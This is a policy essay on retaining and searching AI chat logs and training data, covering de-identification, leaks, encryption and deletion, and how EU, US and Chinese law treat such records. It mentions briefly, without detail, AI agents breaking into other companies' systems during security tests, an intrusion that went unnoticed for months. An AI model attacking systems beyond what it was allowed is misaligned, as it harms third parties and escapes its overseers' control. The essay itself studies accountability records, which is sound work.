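De-identification means removing details that show who someone is. OpenAI's process removes names, contact information and identifying numbers. The company told Stein that the process isn't designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code. OpenAI was arguing against disclosure at the time, but other evidence also suggests that removing names is not enough to protect privacy.

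In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 people with their names removed, and two *Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches. Language models have since made this kind of identification much easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used models to match anonymous online accounts to other profiles or posts by the same people. In their best result, the method found the right match for 68% of accounts, and about nine in ten of its proposed matches were correct. Older methods found almost none at that level of accuracy.

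The people in OpenAI's sample are harder to identify than these examples suggest. AOL grouped each person's searches under one number, and the online accounts contained many posts. A random sample of 20 million from tens of billions of chats includes at most about one chat in a thousand, so someone who had 500 conversations with ChatGPT will probably have at most one in the sample. The lawyers are also under a court order, whereas anyone could download AOL's file. But one long conversation can be enough to identify someone if it includes a résumé or describes an unusual illness in a small town.

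OpenAI could measure the remaining risk of re-identification by paying outside testers to work out who wrote a few thousand de-identified chats from volunteers. The testers should have web access and a strong model, as a determined snoop would. The test would also show how much each layer of redaction helps, so OpenAI could remove enough identifying detail without making the logs unusable.

### Leaks

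Logs can also become public without a court's involvement. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. That summer, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results because users had ticked a box that made shared chats discoverable, probably without realizing what it meant. OpenAI removed the option. In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok, after users pressed its share button.

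404 Media reported a larger leak in early 2026. The makers of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models, had set up their database badly, which let a researcher read about 300 million messages from the app.

None of these cases involved the restricted logs that OpenAI and Anthropic keep to detect misuse. Most arose from sharing features or basic mistakes in setting up a database, so they don't show how likely those logs are to leak. The Chat & Ask AI case does show a risk in leaving logs with customers, because a small company that builds an app on these models may not have the large security teams that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford.

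### Access records, separate keys and deletion dates

Access records, like the tamper-proof one Anthropic keeps of its reviewers' access to stored logs, mainly guard against curious or dishonest employees. They should deter snooping, but only if someone who doesn't work with the reviewers checks them. They don't stop a thief who copies the storage directly.

Separate encryption keys help against such a thief unless she steals the keys too. The provider could also encrypt the text with one key and the account names with another. Its software could then search the text for patterns using code numbers instead of names, and two employees would have to approve before anyone could see whose account a number stood for. This would slow an urgent investigation by a few minutes, which seems a small drawback. But neither measure protects users from a court, because a judge can order a provider that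 holds the keys to decrypt the data.

A fixed deletion date limits the damage in all these cases. A single theft exposes about 24 times as much if the provider keeps logs for two years instead of 30 days. But investigators also lose old evidence, such as the transcript of a break-in that nobody noticed for six months.

Providers that promise to delete chats should say plainly that a court can suspend the deletion, and should tell users promptly if one does. A judge who suspends deletion could set an end date for the suspension from the start and require the provider to bar its ordinary staff from accessing the saved chats.

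## Whether present law already requires these records

A court can order a developer to keep its logs or open its training data, but only after someone sues. The EU, China and some US states also have general rules that apply without a lawsuit. None of these rules would entitle the examiner to an answer about her questions.

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

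Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the software must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the company to keep any of these logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the employer that uses the software, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. A national authority can demand the logs if it gives reasons. The company must also keep the software's technical documentation available for ten years.

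The record of an "event" need not include the full text. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the act requires the log to record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. It has no similar list for hiring software, so the company could arguably record that the software scored an application at 10:14 without keeping the application or the reasons for the score.

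These rules also have little to do with the incidents of 2026. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system by itself, and the agents that broke into other companies' systems were taking security tests. Even if the six-month minimum had applied, Anthropic could lawfully have deleted the transcript of its January break-in before finding it in August.

The logging rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

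### A summary can't answer a question

The rules for general-purpose models started earlier. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required their providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they have to use. It covers every stage of training, and providers have to:

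- choose one of three broad size ranges for each kind of data, such as text or video
- name the large public datasets they used
- describe private datasets in general terms, and name those from third parties only if they are already publicly known
- list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content (small companies list the top 5% or 1,000)
- say whether they used customers' data or synthetic data

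AI providers don't have to disclose the proportions of their training data mix or list individual works. CSPLA (2024), a council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright, had argued that the AI Act allowed a list of the content used. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for replacing the exact figures it had proposed with broad ranges.

Suppose the examiner's questions are on the website of a small exam board. The site may well be too small for the list of domains. If it is listed, the examiner learns that the developer trained on something from the site, but not whether this included her page. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they trained on protected content from an unlisted domain. This is voluntary and covers domains, not particular texts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission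 that supervises these models, checks whether the developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra lists categories of website but no domains. The Commission's notice allows a "summarised narrative form", but according to a footnote, this means giving names such as "example.com". OpenAI's entry therefore seems to fall short of the rule.

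Other developers were slow to publish anything. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI at the time. By August 7, 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries and estimated that about 20 were missing.

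Providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider that can't find some of the information for an older model, despite its best efforts, to explain the gap in the summary. This is reasonable for models built before anyone knew the rules. But Article 53 doesn't require providers to keep the corpus of a new model either, so the Commission may have nothing to check the summary against.

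A case before the EU's highest court shows why the difference between a summary and an answer matters. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. He discussed the questions anyway, and the court doesn't have to follow his advice. The missing evidence could have come from a search of Google's training data, but probably not from a list of domains.

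In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission defends its template but also promises to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help copyright holders get information. It is studying a register in which copyright holders could refuse AI training by submitting digital fingerprints of their works. Developers could compare the same fingerprints with their training data, which would make it easier to answer questions about individual works.

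### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers, evaluate their models and fine them. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluation can require access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that run it. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging of what the Commission's evaluators do, which would help keep their test questions secret.

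The regulation doesn't mention training data, but it says that access may include everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission could therefore argue that it may search the corpus if employees can. A provider could reply that the power covers access to a model, and that the corpus isn't part of the model. The Commission could instead use its separate power to demand information to require the provider to run a search and report the result. Neither power helps if the provider has deleted the records.

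The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission also sent questions about security to developers of some of the most advanced models. It is interested in how they monitor the use of released models and how much access they give outside evaluators.

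*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Some lawyers dispute the act's scope because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission may have no right to the records that revealed the most serious incidents so far.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers incidents in more detail. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a company that signs the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include a root-cause analysis. It must also keep all related documents for at least five years. These duties apply once somebody has noticed an incident, so they don't prevent a company from deleting the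 transcript of one that nobody has noticed yet.

### State laws and a federal bill in the United States

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such rules with nutrition labels. Such a summary can help someone choose between products, but the examiner needs to know whether a particular item is in the data.

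xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025. It argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, forces companies to speak and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against a duty to answer individual questions in confidence.

California's SB 53 also took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths,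 injuries and catastrophic risks, so Anthropic's break-ins might not have counted.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed would also have required them to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat, and to keep the results until five years after they stopped offering the model. Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Neither state requires developers to keep their training data or ordinary output logs.

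The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let copyright owners subpoena AI developers without first filing a lawsuit. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could get the subpoena from a court clerk. The developer would then have to hand over copies of her works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty. If it didn't comply, courts would presume that the developer had copied her works unless it proved otherwise.

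The examiner could use this if she owned the copyright in her questions, but a researcher looking for poisoned documents or instructions for making weapons could not. The presumption would give developers a reason to keep their training data, though the bill wouldn't directly require it.

### Inspections in China

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep network logs for at least six months. The logs record events such as connections and security incidents, and need not contain conversations. According to the Future of Life Institute, separate rules from 2023 require providers of synthetic content to preserve records when they remove illegal or harmful material, and to report it to the authorities.

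The Interim Measures for generative AI services, another set of rules from 2023, let inspectors make a provider explain the source, size and type of its training data and how people labeled it. The provider must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. This could include running a search, though the rules don't say so.

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee (2024) comes closer to requiring a search. It requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. This check would reveal a dataset full of banned material, but it would almost certainly miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus.

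### The duties compared

| Law or code | Keep | Search | Trace a cause | Show to an authority | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Logs for six months, documents for ten years | Check training data for bias and gaps | Investigate known risks | Logs, documents and training data | Not the logs or training data |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | No | No general duty | Documents and access to the model; training data unclear | Summary of training content |
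| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Incident documents for five years | No | Root cause of serious incidents | Incident reports | Not the logs or training data |
| California AB 2013 | No | No | No | No | Summary of datasets |
| California SB 53 | Full versions of redacted documents for five years | No | No | Incident reports and risk summaries | Safety framework and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Full versions of safety documents for at least five years | No | No | Incident reports | Safety framework |
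| TRAIN Act (bill) | No direct duty | In effect, for a copyright owner's works | No | No, the owner gets the answer | No |
| China | Network logs for six months | Sample training data, under the standard | No | Explanation of training data | Not the logs or training data |

The AI Act gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems full access to the systems' training data where they need it for their work. But if a company builds hiring software on an OpenAI model, it may hold only the examples it used to adapt that model. The authority would need some other power to search the data OpenAI used to train it.

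### Rules that require deletion

The AI Act's six-month minimum gives way to data protection law, including the GDPR, which doesn't set a number of days.

Suppose a rejected job applicant asks the software company to delete her record after two months. The company can refuse, because the right to deletion has an exception for data that the law requires a company to keep. But the exception covers only what the logging duty makes necessary, so if a code number would work as well as her name, the company should remove the name.

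The provider of an ordinary chatbot can't rely on this exception, because the AI Act doesn't require it to log conversations. The provider has to show instead that its interest in security outweighs the user's interest in privacy. Besides making careless companies keep records, a new law that required chat logs would therefore make it harder for users to get their conversations deleted.

If a developer removes someone's medical story from its stored training data, the data no longer matches what the model trained on. The developer could keep a hash of the deleted document and a note of when it removed the text. An auditor could still check the rest of the data against a fingerprint published before training, but she couldn't search the deleted document.

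The AI Act requires some deletion. It lets developers use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias if other data isn't enough. They must record why they needed the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outsider who later doubts the result can read that explanation but can't repeat the test on the same data.

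### Arguments over a new duty

Supporters of a new duty can point out that developers now decide what evidence will exist. Anthropic kept the transcripts that revealed its break-ins, but another company could delete such records after a week without violating any of these rules. The machines and storage are also cheap for a large developer.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that better safety records would help developers too. They cite aviation, where software makers must document their work so that auditors can trace it, and research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. They also describe a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

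By the same reasoning, a US court might decide that a developer was careless to delete its test transcripts, even without a new law. The comparison is imperfect because a radio can warn a crew before a storm, while a log mostly helps after the damage is done.

The liability argument is also weaker for raw logs than for governance documents, because a log can prove that a developer caused harm as easily as it can prove that the developer took care. After watching OpenAI's legal battle, a company's lawyers might well advise it to keep fewer records. Companies can't be relied on to see record-keeping as in their interest, which is a reason to make some of it compulsory.

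The best argument for waiting is that the Commission has had its powers only since August, has promised to review the template, and may get useful answers from providers without a new law. Privacy is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to a requirement to keep chat logs.

Bruegel's *European Union still caught AI copyright bind* argues that the cost of tracing works to their owners can justify exceptions to copyright. This is a good objection to making developers identify and pay every owner, but a weaker objection to making them answer an owner who comes to them with the text.

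The burden on small developers depends on how lawmakers write the duty. Indexing a small corpus is cheap, but handling requests could cost much more. If an employee spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 requests, the work would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person. An automatic search form would reduce that work. Fines could add to the burden. The maximum under the EU's rules for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its sales.

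California avoids much of this with its revenue threshold. The EU instead gives smaller companies lighter duties, such as the shorter list of domains. It also excuses many open models from some documentation, as Mishcon de Reya notes, but not from the public summary.

A logging duty would make little sense for the developer of an open model that other people run on their own machines, because the developer never receives their prompts or outputs. The duty would have to fall on whoever offers the model as a service. A developer that already publishes its whole training corpus should not have to build a query service too, since anyone can download the data and search it.
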